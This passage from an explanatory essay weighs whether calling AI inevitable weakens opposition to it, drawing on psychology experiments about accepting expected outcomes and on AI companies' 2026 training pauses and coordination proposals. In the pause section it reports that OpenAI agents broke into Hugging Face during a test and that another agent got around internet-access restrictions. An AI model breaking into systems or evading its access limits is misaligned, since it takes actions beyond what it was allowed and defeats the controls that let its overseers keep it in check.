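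Leach also notices that industry representatives described AI as unstoppable while warning that strict rules could stall it. She calls this a contradiction. The representatives could answer that American rules would stop only American companies and leave AI development to China. That would be consistent, but like Vinge's argument, it does not rule out an agreement between countries.

### Experiments on accepting what seems certain

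Psychologists have tested whether people like an outcome more when they expect it. Before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave 288 people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Both Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, even if he belonged to the other party, but people without a party preference did not. In a second study, 203 students responded similarly to possible changes in tuition fees, but only when the changes were large enough to matter to them. Both studies were published in 2002.

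People seem to react differently to a restriction that is certain than to one that is almost certain. In 2012 Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some people that a lower speed limit would definitely come into force, and others that there was still a small chance it would not. The first group came to view the lower limit more favourably, while the second became more opposed to it. If this applies to AI, calling it inevitable could weaken opposition, while calling it very likely could strengthen it.

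In three later field studies, published in 2018, Laurin questioned people just before and just after a real change that they already knew was coming. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it took effect. People who disapproved of Donald Trump became slightly less negative about him after his inauguration in January 2017. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers there remembered having smoked less in those places than they had reported before the ban.

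These experiments apply only partly to the singularity. They concerned decisions by voters and governments that would take effect within days or months, and Laurin found that attitudes shifted most when a change became real, even though people had been expecting it. A forecast for 2045 should have a weaker effect. Many people also don't believe superhuman AI is certain, so the prediction may provoke hostility, as the speed limit did.

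None of the experiments measured whether people stopped trying to prevent an outcome, which is what critics of inevitability fear. Research on elections comes closer. In 2020 Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported that people were more certain of a result after seeing a candidate's chance of winning than after seeing the expected vote share. In a voting game with small payments, people were also less likely to vote when the odds were lopsided. Citizens who regard AI as unstoppable may plausibly be less likely to campaign against it, whereas executives who believe AGI is coming have a reason to do more.

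### Pausing alone and pausing together in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most convinced that AGI is near, both slowed some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

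No treaty required these decisions, and the companies presumably lost time and money by making them. They are good evidence against the view that a company in a race can never stop. But the companies paused mainly to fix problems with their own systems, and OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The pauses therefore do not show that the industry could agree to slow AI development.

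Their competitors did not wait either. Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

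On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". These responses fit poorly with Fisher and Severini's expectation that belief in AGI makes competitors race. Amodei believes that AI has started to improve itself, and he gives this as a reason to slow down. Believing that a powerful technology is close can evidently make people want an agreement with their competitors as well as a lead over them.

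In the two-company model, public statements like these could raise each company's estimate of p, the chance that the other will hold back. But Anthropic committed only to admitting the outside evaluators, and Altman promised to match that commitment. Evaluators could make a later agreement easier to check, but their presence doesn't slow anyone down.

Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that, after the change in February, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This kind of change is what one would expect from the argument from competition, because the company would now pause only when it was unlikely to lose its position by doing so. The pauses in August show that it could still hold back particular projects without the pledge.

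The government could change the incentives by making every American company slow down together, but President Trump has refused. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks about the technology. Those talks could lead to negotiations over the pace of AI development, but they do not limit either country yet.

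The evidence that a slowdown can last would be stronger if a company passed up a chance to overtake a rival and let others verify that it had done so. The company would also have to hold back for longer than it takes to repair a fault. By early October 2026, no leading company was known to have delayed a model because a competitor had stopped.
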